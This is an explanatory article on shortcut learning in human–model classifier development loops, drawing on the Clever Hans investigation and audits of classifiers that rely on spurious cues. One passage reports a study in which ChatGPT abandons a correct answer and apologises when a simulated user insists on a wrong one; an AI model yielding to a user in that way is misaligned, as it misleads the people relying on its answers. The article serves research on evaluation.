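# Unintended shortcut learning when people and models develop a classifier in repeated rounds

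## How people and models build a classifier together

A classifier assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels. It may sort social media posts into "hate speech" and "not hate speech", or record for each X-ray report whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Traditionally, people label thousands of examples and then train a network on them. Many teams now work in rounds with a language model instead, in a cycle called the development loop. The model labels the data and proposes rules for the hard cases, a person corrects labels or accepts rules, and the model labels everything again. The cycle repeats until the results look good enough.

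A classifier developed in this loop can predict the right labels from a feature that merely correlates with them in the available data. It then fails on data where the correlation doesn't hold. This problem, which researchers call shortcut learning, is easy to miss. They call a model that scores well because of a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to count but was reacting to cues from his questioner.

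### Concepts, cues and shortcuts

Suppose a political scientist wants to find the hateful posts on a web forum. Her idea of what counts as hateful, say attacking people for belonging to a group, is the intended concept. The codebook is the set of definitions and rules she writes for whoever labels the posts, and it usually leaves out part of the concept. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a published codebook that sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or only describes. The original coders went through several rounds of training and reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Other coders, working from the published text alone, reached about 0.43. Apparently the codebook left out some of what the original coders knew.

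What a model uses to fill that gap depends on the classifier's design. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts two designs. A traditional safety classifier is trained on labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, so it learns whatever the examples marked unsafe have in common. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are language models that take the written policy as input along with the item to be classified, so a developer can change a rule without retraining.

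A written policy reduces guesswork, but how much depends on its wording. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small model for labelling content, gives the example of a rule against offensive content about protected groups, which is so vague that the model can rely on broad cultural associations about what is offensive. Defining violence and listing the groups forces the model to rely on the text instead. Even clear definitions may not be enough. Tai and Li cite earlier findings that language models sometimes rely on a label's name or on surface wording when the codebook defines the label differently.

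Suppose the forum has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The name of one minority group appears in 90 of the hateful posts and 10 of the harmless ones. The name is a cue because it correlates with the label in these data but isn't part of the intended concept. A classifier that flags every post containing the name relies on a shortcut.

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define this formally. Some input features are relevant to solving a task in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the intended task, which the posts and labels alone can't identify. If the political scientist had wanted to count mentions of the minority, the name would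 be a relevant feature and the classifier would be fine.

According to the same survey, cues get into data in two ways. Some exist in the world. In the survey's running example, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds appear more often against water, so the background predicts the label even in a fair sample. Other cues come from how someone collected the data. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label just as well. On the forum, better sampling could remove a cue introduced by data collection, but hateful posts tend to name their targets wherever they are collected.

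Steinmann and colleagues point first to the task itself to explain why models use the cue when the relevant features are also present. Training rewards correct labels, however the model gets them. It tends to favour the cue if the cue is easier to learn than the concept, or less noisy. Very large models may simply memorise the few examples that contradict the cue.

### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy, the share of items with the right label, is a poor guide when one label is rare. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ran Score*, had a language model read 300 chest X-ray reports for 21 kinds of finding. Before any revision of its instructions, the model was right about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in 98.3% of the reports, and yet it caught only 28.6% of the actual cases. Developers therefore look at two other figures. Precision is the share of items given a label that deserve it. Recall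 is the share of items deserving the label that get it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. For pneumothorax, precision was a perfect 1.000 but F1 was only 0.444, because recall was low.

The forum shortcut does much better than that. It flags 100 posts, including 90 of the 100 hateful ones, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9, which most teams would be happy with.

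The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which uses new items from the same source as the development data. It catches classifiers that fit the development items too closely. For this reason, a clinical tutorial, *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, insists that developers test prompt changes only on development sets, never on the final evaluation data. In the radiology project, radiologists analysed the model's errors and revised its prompt over several rounds, and average F1 across the 21 findings rose from 0.753 to 0.956. The reference labels were solid, since six radiologists had annotated every report independently and no model had contributed. But the project used the same 300 reports for revising and scoring, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be too high.

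A held-out test would not expose the shortcut in the forum example, however. In new posts from the same forum, the name still appears mostly in hateful posts, so the shortcut again scores about 0.9. A cue-breaking test, in which the cue no longer matches the label, would expose it. Such a test could use 50 hateful posts without the name and 50 harmless posts with it. Each post is a counterexample, an item on which the cue and the concept call for different labels. The shortcut gets all 100 wrong, and its F1 falls to 0. Tai and Li make the more general point that a model can reach the same agreement score by applying the written rules or by using other cues to arrive at the labels.

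### Co-DETECT, step by step

In *Co-DETECT*, Xiong, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe a complete development loop for labelling text. They start from the observation that experts know more than they can write down, and that people are bad at noticing the limits of their own knowledge. They argue that a language model can help find edge cases, items that the codebook does not clearly settle, while a person decides what to do about them.

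The user supplies a file of 500 to 1,000 texts and a draft codebook with a task definition and a list of labels. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then labels every text and reports its confidence in each label. Where its confidence is low, it also explains what makes the text hard to label, using a rule of the form "when [case], do [action]".

Rules written for single texts tend to be too specific to be useful for others. The system therefore converts the case descriptions into numerical vectors that capture their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters of 10 to 20. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, then writes more general rules to cover each cluster. This cluster size is a compromise, because the model was more likely to make things up with more than 20 descriptions and wrote rules that were too narrow with fewer than five. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 merges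 overlapping rules so that similar cases get the same instructions.

A dashboard shows each text as a point on a scatter plot, with larger points for less certain labels. It also lists suggested edge cases with examples next to the plot. The user adds the rules that seem reasonable, edits them freely, and presses "Iterate". GPT-4.1 then labels the whole collection again using the longer codebook.

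On the forum, GPT-4.1 might be unsure about a few news items on crimes against the minority, and DeepSeek-R1 might propose that posts which mention a group without attacking it are not hateful. That rule would bring the codebook closer to the concept. But a cluster of ambiguous posts might also yield the rule "when a post names the minority and its tone is unclear, label it hateful", which might be right for nearly all the examples displayed beside it. If the political scientist accepts that rule, the cue becomes part of the codebook and every later round will apply it.

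### What the evaluation of Co-DETECT measured

Ten people tried the system for about 45 minutes each, on tasks and texts from their own research. Five were co-authors of the paper, though new to the workflow. All ten were satisfied with the system's help in writing guidelines, and nine thought it might turn up edge cases they had not known about. Six agreed that it clearly identified relevant edge cases, and four worried that it was missing some. Because the group was small and half were co-authors, the ratings are best read as a sign that people can use the tool.

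Three of the participants then picked one or two texts at random from each cluster and judged whether the suggested description fitted. It did for 33 of 41 texts, or 80%. Xiong and colleagues report that an expert often needed less than five seconds per text, which they take as a sign that supervision is not very burdensome. Five seconds may well be enough for this check, but nobody timed the harder task of judging whether the rule attached to a description expresses the intended concept.

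The last part of the evaluation compared GPT-4.1's labels under the original codebook with its labels after one round of additions. The comparison used two existing datasets with human labels, one for hate speech and one for emotions.

| Task | F1 before | F1 after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Gab Hate Corpus) | 0.214 | 0.252 |
| Positive emotions (GoEmotions) | 0.030 | 0.330 |
| Negative emotions (GoEmotions) | 0.282 | 0.305 |

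According to the paper, the large jump occurred because GPT-4.1 hardly ever assigned a positive emotion that the first codebook did not name, so recall started close to zero and new rules could raise it a lot. The other two scores rose by 0.04 and 0.02 and remain low. The paper does not specify whether the new rules came from the same texts that produced the scores, so it is unclear whether this was a held-out test.

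The evaluation did not test for shortcuts, because it included no texts where relying on a suspected cue would give the wrong label. The participants checked that descriptions fitted texts, and F1 measured agreement with existing labels. A rule based on such a cue could do well on both.

In their broader impact statement, Xiong and colleagues warn that repeated feedback and rule-writing may produce unintended shortcuts, a danger they compare to the Clever Hans phenomenon. Their method assumes that a model's labels improve as its confidence rises. If the system selects and groups edge cases mainly by the model's confidence, the resulting rules may reinforce the model's biases, and the clusters may reflect spurious correlations between texts and labels rather than real difficulties. This process could produce impressive gains without any real understanding of the subject.

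The statement reports no experiment, so it is a warning about what could happen. The warning is plausible, if only because a shortcut can produce confident labels, which don't trigger a rule for anyone to examine. The paper recommends that users add only rules that domain experts have verified. But the person at the dashboard already accepts or edits every rule, so in practice this means taking more care at an existing step. The recommendation also assumes that an expert can judge a proposed rule on its merits after reading the model's argument for it, despite anchoring, the tendency of a suggested answer to influence the person who sees it.

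### Where such loops are in use

Content moderation is the most visible use. *LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), written at Google, mostly by trust and safety staff, describes a loop for developing language-model classifiers and lists enforcing content policies among its applications. Developers run the classifier, study where it fails, revise the prompt and run it again. They validate the classifier before release and monitor it afterwards. Feedback can come from human experts or from a stronger model acting as judge. The framework measures progress partly by how evenly the classes divide the data and how closely they match topics that a language model found on its own. A classifier could improve on both measures while drifting from what its developers meant. Meta gives less detail in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), but says that people write the policies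 and train and evaluate the AI systems, and that teams adjust the models after release when problems appear.

In social science, the codebook is often what gets revised. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends that researchers revise their classification rules by trial and error and keep reviewing disagreements until clearer instructions no longer resolve them. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a study of labelling tutoring conversations, a model drafts new codebook entries from the disagreements among six other models, without seeing any expert labels. Experts then validate the entries for selected labels. Tai and Li's audit has a stricter rule for revisions. They change the codebook only where a reviewer finds the same defect in most of the misjudged documents examined, and they don't use results on held-out data to choose or word the changes.

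Medical labelling follows the same pattern, as in the radiology prompt described above. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) let a system annotate 55 to 90% of radiology reports automatically and send low-confidence cases to experts. In *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, each round can add hand-labelled sentences, update the guidelines and improve the rules that pre-label sentences. A classifier from an earlier round may replace those rules, and its output then becomes the starting point for the next round of human work.

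The remaining uses are in building AI systems. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, which shapes what the language model learns to do. The training data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) included 26 million curated pairs of answers, too many for people to compare by hand. The curation combined human checks with language-model judges guided by people. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which have written human critiques, and uses another model to turn human-derived material into scoring rubrics.

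Safety filters block harmful or off-topic requests and answers. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in production at Uber that uses written lists of what to allow and what to block. A language model drafts the first allowlist by reading the code of the system the filter will protect, and feedback from live traffic then refines both lists.

The data for such filters can come from a similar division of labour. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three language models labelled conversations as safe or unsafe and named the type of violation. Their label was final for the 20,133 conversations on which all three agreed, and human experts decided the other 12,327 (38% of the total). If the three models agreed on a conversation because they relied on the same cue, this procedure would not have sent it to an expert.

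## The horse Clever Hans and how his teacher trained him

In the summer of 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard every day. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. He appeared to add fractions, read German words, work out dates and pick the wrong note out of a chord. Von Osten had taught him for about four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, and he rewarded right answers with bread and carrots.

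Von Osten had good reasons to think the lessons had worked. Hans solved problems he had never practised, and he answered strangers while his master was away. Schillings, a zoologist and traveller, was sceptical until he got correct answers from Hans himself. In September a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched von Osten closely and saw him give the horse no signals. It ruled out deliberate tricks and recommended a proper investigation.

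Hans could answer new sums from new questioners, which amounts to passing a held-out test. But the questioners usually knew the answer, and those who got correct answers from him revealed it with the same small movement, so the cue was present in the new trials too.

The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a member of the commission, led the investigation that October and November, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) reports the experiments in detail and tries to explain how the horse came to depend on the movement.

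### Questions to which nobody present knew the answer

Pfungst's basic method was to ask Hans questions that no person present could answer. For the reading test, someone held up a numbered card that only the horse could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these blind trials with trials in which the questioner knew the answer, so that von Osten could not blame the failures on a tired or moody horse.

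| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In one series von Osten asked the questions himself. Hans tapped 14 times when shown an 8 that von Osten had not seen, and 8 times once von Osten knew the number. Pfungst attributed the few correct answers in the blind trials to chance. Some of them probably came from the horse's habit of tapping three times when he had no guidance.

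### The movement that stopped the tapping

The blind trials showed that Hans needed some cue from the questioner, but not what the cue was. To test whether it was visual, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. In another 11 trials, the observers could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. Hans struggled to see the questioner, but as far as Pfungst could tell, he never looked at the objects he was supposed to count.

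Pfungst then watched von Osten and found the cue. After asking a question, von Osten leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Schillings and Pfungst made the same movement, and Pfungst had been getting correct answers from Hans before he knew why.

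In the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse. He tapped with his hand while 25 people, one at a time, concentrated on a number. When he reached the number, all but two of them made an involuntary movement, seldom as large as a millimetre.

Finally, he made the movements on purpose. When he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. He ran 26 such trials with similar results. These counterexamples are stronger evidence than the blind trials because they show that Hans followed the cue when it conflicted with the arithmetic.

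### Tests that seemed to clear the horse

Several earlier tests had suggested the opposite, and Pfungst worked out why. Before using the large blinders, he had tried a smaller pair, supplied by von Osten, that stuck out at an angle. In 108 trials with these, Hans was right 82% of the time when he saw the questioner and 24% when he did not. But in 39 of the trials nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those.

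When it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner, von Osten counted the trial as "unseen." Hans would then have been right in about 34 of 64 unseen trials, or 53%, and nobody would have concluded that he depended on sight. Schillings had gotten correct answers in 50% of trials with the small blinders, and a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans still answered correctly with blinders on.

In the calendar test, the answers reached Hans through a bystander rather than the questioner. Pfungst asked him for the weekday of 14 dates, and Hans got four right. The horse's keeper was present and confirmed that he had known the answers for those four, which were only about a week away. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, the keeper no longer knew the answers and Hans failed. From then on, everyone present had to be ignorant of the answer, not just the questioner.

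Von Osten had also run his own experiment. He believed that Hans could hear a question that the questioner only thought, so he compared trials in which he blocked the supposed sound with trials in which he let it through. Hans was wrong in 19 of the 20 blocked trials and right in all 28 of the others. The theory was false despite this clear result. When Pfungst repeated the comparison, Hans got some of the blocked trials right, and Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not think the question. Pfungst attributes the original result to autosuggestion. Von Osten expected Hans to fail the blocked trials, and presumably his movements followed his expectations.

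Von Osten would try to mislead Hans by saying "2 times 2 is 5, is it not?", and Hans would tap four times. His admirers treated this as a main argument that the horse thought for himself. Pfungst tried it and found that Hans tapped four times if the questioner was thinking of "2 times 2" and five times if he was thinking of "5". Von Osten said the wrong answer aloud, but he knew the right one and signalled it.

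### How the habit probably arose

These experiments showed how Hans answered in 1904, but not how he had learned to, because nobody had recorded his four years of lessons. In his sixth chapter, Pfungst therefore reconstructs the training from von Osten's description of his teaching method and from how von Osten and Hans behaved during the investigation. He calls this reconstruction probable.

Pfungst first describes how von Osten laid several coloured cloths on the ground, named a colour and waited for Hans to fetch the right one. While he waited, he faced that cloth and stared at it to see whether Hans would choose it. Hans mostly failed at first, but he got a carrot whenever he happened to walk where von Osten was looking. The correct colour kept changing, but von Osten always looked at the right cloth, so Hans could get the same reward by following his gaze without learning any colours.

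The tapping lessons would have worked in much the same way. Von Osten set up three pins, asked for three taps and bent down to watch the hoof. At the third tap he straightened up without realizing it. The movement startled Hans, who sometimes stopped, and von Osten rewarded him only when he did. The pins, the balls on the counting frame and the spoken numbers differed from one exercise to the next, and only the teacher's movement at the end stayed the same.

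Von Osten rewarded correct answers but could not see how the horse had reached them, so he unintentionally rewarded attention to his head. Steinmann and colleagues describe the same mechanism in model training. In the reconstruction, von Osten then kept adjusting his teaching, and most of his adjustments preserved the cue.

The teacher may have noticed that Hans chose the wrong cloth whenever the teacher moved during a trial. He would have thought the movement distracted Hans and deliberately stood still, which kept his gaze steady and easy to follow. When he added more cloths, his gaze no longer indicated a single cloth as precisely, and Hans made more errors. The teacher blamed inattention and began to call out "look there!" whenever Hans went for the wrong cloth. Hans learned to keep moving until the calling stopped.

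The tests of 1904 fit this account well. In 103 colour trials, von Osten's posture alone led Hans to the right cloth 37% of the time, and his calls raised the total to 54%. In 73% of his errors, Hans picked the cloth next to the right one, whatever its colour. When the investigators asked von Osten to stop calling because it influenced the horse's choice, he answered that this was exactly his intention. He thought the calls helped Hans concentrate.

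The cue also became harder to see as Hans improved. According to Pfungst, von Osten grew less tense, so his involuntary movements shrank, and the horse learned to respond to smaller and smaller ones. By the time experts looked for a signal, it was almost invisible. Pfungst saw the movements become somewhat larger again after the blinder tests had upset Hans's performance and von Osten had to retrain him.

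Von Osten's lesson plan also hid the problem. He didn't move on to the number 5 until Hans had mastered 4, and he never asked about anything he had not yet taught. Pfungst remarks that if von Osten had asked for the logarithm of 1,000, he would have been amazed to get the right answer. Stumpf suggests the cube root of 729 as a similar check. A correct answer to a question the pupil has had no chance to learn is a warning sign, but a careful teacher who goes step by step never asks such a question.

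Von Osten dismissed other warning signs. Hans found it harder to tap once than to handle fractions, because a questioner who has only just begun to concentrate can't relax after a single tap. Von Osten knew about this weakness but considered it unimportant. He even showed the investigators that when he asked for 7 but stood up at 5, Hans stopped at 5. He repeated this five times and considered it a whim of the horse.

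The influence also ran from learner to teacher. In one laboratory test Pfungst asked a volunteer to think "left" or "right" and guessed which from his eye movements. He announced his guesses by raising an arm for "left" and lowering it for "right". The volunteer's eyes moved sideways at first, but after seven trials they moved up for "left" and down for "right", without his noticing. Two other volunteers also changed their gestures, though less completely. Pfungst thought he and Schillings had picked up their signal for "no" in the same way, from watching Hans shake his head. This evidence shows that someone guiding a learner can unknowingly change his behaviour to match the learner's. But it concerns gestures in a handful of people, so it doesn't show that a reviewer's judgement would adapt to a model's answers.

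Pfungst thinks it very unlikely that von Osten deliberately trained Hans to follow signals, which is the main rival explanation. Von Osten charged no admission, lent the horse to strangers and turned down a variety theatre that offered at least 30,000 marks a month. The error rates are better evidence than his character. In the tests with cloths, von Osten failed about as often as Pfungst did when Pfungst gave his signals involuntarily. When Pfungst gave them deliberately, he could get through a whole row of cloths without an error, which von Osten never managed. There is therefore good evidence that the habit was accidental, but the order in which it formed remains a guess.

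### Two meanings of "Clever Hans effect"

Writers on AI now use the horse's name for two problems. In the first, the cue lies in the data, so the shortcut works without a person present. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) uses the term for solving a task through shortcuts or cues, and looks for them in multiple-choice tests of language models. The paper trains a simple statistical model on single words and pairs of words from the questions, to measure how well these alone predict the correct choice. It also cites an earlier finding that BERT, an older language model, had used the word "a" to pick the right alternative in one dataset. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, apply the term to models that learn without labels, and define it as making accurate predictions that are "right for the wrong reasons". The image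 classifiers named after the horse are also examples of this first problem.

In the second meaning, the cue comes from a person who knows the answer. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) applies this meaning to people who test a language model by prompting it repeatedly. The model proposes a plan, the user says something is wrong, and the model tries again. If the user can tell right plans from wrong ones, the model may only be guessing while the user steers it to the solution, perhaps without meaning to. The user also decides when the model stops, much as von Osten's head movements cued Hans to stop tapping.

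Kambhampati would therefore ask who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only tell the model to try again. He also points out that the method is of doubtful use to someone who doesn't know the answer and can't check it, which is the situation most users are in.

He made this argument to support a broader claim that language models retrieve text and do not reason. That claim was based on models up to GPT-4, and later systems have made it outdated. The point about prompting doesn't depend on that claim, because a capable model can also benefit from hints, and its score will then include some of the user's knowledge.

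One remedy is to have a program give the feedback instead of a person. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a program checks each plan, lists its faults and sends them back to the model, for up to 15 rounds. The program also helps the model by passing on information about the right answer, but unlike a user's unintended hints, this help follows fixed rules and can be read afterwards.

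Another remedy is to have the user believe a wrong answer. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user who believed a wrong solution. The two then had to agree on an answer. In one example, four friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each, and ChatGPT correctly answered that each gets 14 slices. When the simulated user said 4, with nonsensical reasoning, ChatGPT apologised for its supposed mistake.

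Wang and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the model opening the discussion and once with the user opening it. On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT accepted a wrong answer in 24% of conversations on average, and in at least one of the two conversations for 42% of the questions. Even when ChatGPT was confident, having solved a question correctly in all nine repeated attempts, it accepted a wrong answer in at least one conversation 35% of the time.

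These figures describe models from the spring of 2023, not current ones. They also cover only half of Kambhampati's argument. They show that a user could talk a model out of a right answer. It is reasonable to infer that a knowledgeable user could also talk the same model into a right answer, but the experiment did not test this.

### A reviewer also changes the labels

Both meanings apply to the development loop, since a reviewer can steer the model during a session and the data can also contain cues. But the comparison with Hans fails in an important respect, because von Osten could reward the wrong behaviour but could not change the correct answer to a sum, and any visitor could check the horse's answer against it.

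A person who reviews a classifier's output has more influence than Hans's teacher, who affected only the horse's answers, because the reviewer can also change which answers count as correct. Suppose the model labels a harmless news item as hateful because the item names the minority, and the political scientist, reading quickly, accepts the label. The item now counts as hateful in her data. The model may learn from it in the next round, and if she uses the same labels to score the classifier, its mistake will count as a correct answer.

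The other difference is that Hans always needed to see a questioner who knew the answer. His ability vanished as soon as Pfungst hid the questioner or used one who didn't. A finished classifier labels new posts without a person present, so if it relies on the minority's name, it will keep doing so.

Blind trials like Pfungst's would catch only part of the problem. Hiding the right answers from the user can reveal whether the user has been steering the model, but detecting a shortcut the classifier has already learned requires a test that separates the cue from the right answer, like the trial in which Hans tapped 14 for 3 plus 4. People who have not seen the model's output would have to label that test, because a reviewer who has already accepted the model's mistakes may repeat them.

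## Classifiers found to rely on the wrong cue

To find a shortcut in a finished classifier, researchers usually remove a suspected cue, or add it where it doesn't belong, and check whether the answers change. Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans in much the same way.

### A tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) coined the term "Clever Hans predictors" in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two classifiers that recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics about small patches of an image. The other was a deep neural network that had already been trained on a much larger collection of pictures. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the horse pictures above the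 rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

The team then computed heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a decision. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The pictures came from a standard benchmark of 9,963 pictures, but apparently nobody had noticed the tags before.

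The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the network.

Most horse pictures had no tag, so the tag can't explain the older classifier's whole score. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on hurdles and other surroundings. It recognised boats mainly by the water, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The researchers attribute the difference between the two classifiers partly to the network's earlier training on more varied pictures.

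But the network recognised aeroplanes by strips that its developers had added while preparing the data. It needed square images, so they filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the picture's edge, which around aeroplanes mostly produced plain blue strips. Changing the filling strongly changed the network's output. The researchers missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps together.

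### Fake news and house style

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited classifiers trained on a popular collection of real and fake news. All 21,417 real articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, but deleting this obvious cue hardly helped.

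A simple word-frequency classifier reached an F1 of 0.994 on held-out articles. Verma removed the agency's name and all duplicate articles, and F1 fell only to 0.981. When he also deleted the 1,000 most influential words, F1 was still 0.926. The remaining cue was house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real news, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to fake news.

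Verma then tried the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. Given one false and one true statement, the classifiers scored the false one as more likely to be fake only 54 to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the change of format may account for some of the drop. Still, the result gives no sign that the classifiers had learned anything general about truth.

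A more powerful model didn't solve the problem. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, reached an F1 of 0.999 on held-out articles, but its average precision fell by 12.9 points when Verma tested it on topics missing from the training data. The best simple classifier fell by only 5.2 points. Testing the simple classifier on later articles from the same collection revealed almost none of this weakness, presumably because the publishers' style had stayed the same.

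### Medical classifiers that don't need the patient

Medical data also contain traces of where and how they were collected. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that large models for tissue slides pick up differences between scanners and between laboratories' preparation methods, which makes diagnoses much less accurate. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain) mentions skin cancer classifiers that relied on a ruler in the picture. Doctors may be more likely to measure a lesion that worries them.

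A direct way to test such a classifier is to hide the part of the data that should show the disease. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cite a study in which covering the lungs on chest X-rays did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers. Their own audit, from September 2026, applies the same idea to speech.

Researchers hope to detect conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease from a person's voice. Earlier work on one dataset identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings alone. Jouaiti and Ma examined five other widely used datasets. They trained one type of classifier on full recordings, on the first second only, and on the passages in which software detected no speech. They always tested on new speakers and repeated the experiments with three sets of acoustic features and with noise-reduced audio.

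The table shows the lowest and highest weighted F1 scores across the three feature sets, for audio without noise reduction. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each class in proportion to the size of the class.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 |
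| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 |

In four of the five datasets, classifiers did about as well on silence as on the full recordings. The exception was MDVR-KCL, where they did much worse without speech. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict, but it shows that a recording can reveal where it was made. Location becomes a cue whenever patients and healthy volunteers are recorded in different places.

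The other three results are not equally reliable. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them includes about three people. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants were not depressed, so always predicting "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The actual scores were barely higher, so neither speech nor silence helped the classifiers much in detecting depression.

Neurovoz is better evidence, with 54 patients and 58 healthy speakers. Its protocol called for the same equipment and surroundings for everyone, yet classifiers scored nearly the same on silence as on speech. Noise reduction lowered the silence scores to between 0.48 and 0.62, which suggests that background sound was part of the cue. But Jouaiti and Ma did not identify the source, and the "silent" passages may also contain breathing or other sounds related to the illness.

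In TORGO, the most influential features were related to loudness, which depends partly on the microphone's position. The researchers equalised the volume to remove this suspected cue, but classifiers trained on silence still scored 0.92.

### Crowd workers who gave away the answer

In the language inference dataset SNLI, the cue came from the people who produced the labelled examples. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning that it could be true or false. To build the dataset, crowd workers read a sentence, usually a photo caption, and wrote one new sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

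Judging how two sentences are logically related should require reading both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair in the SNLI dataset. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the classifier reached 52 to 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

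The workers' habits made this possible. A quick way to write a false sentence is to add "no" or "nobody", or to say that someone is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many captions described dogs, so workers wrote false sentences about cats. For true sentences, they made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral sentences, they often added a reason or purpose that the caption didn't mention, which also made these sentences longer.

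Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which used a scene of two dogs running through a field as an example. The true sentence said that there were animals outdoors, and the neutral one said that some puppies were running to catch a stick. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of true sentences, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral ones. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. They base this on the matching vocabulary and didn't try other instructions, but a codebook could plausibly create an unintended cue in this way.

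To test whether leading models used the cue, the team split the test items into "easy" ones, which the simple classifier had got right from the second sentence alone, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92 to 93% on the easy SNLI items and 69 to 73% on the hard ones. They had learned more than the wording the simple classifier used, since a model relying only on that wording would have failed every hard item. The hard items may also be difficult for other reasons, so the cue may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the overall scores of 85 to 87% overstated the models' ability at inference.

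This case is the most relevant to the development loop because the labels can all be correct. For example, "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about people in a park. A reviewer who checked items one at a time would accept every label, since the problem only appears when someone compares the wording of many items across labels.

Removing suspicious items can also create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers delete every contradiction containing the word "no", the word will appear mostly in true and neutral sentences and become a cue for those labels instead.

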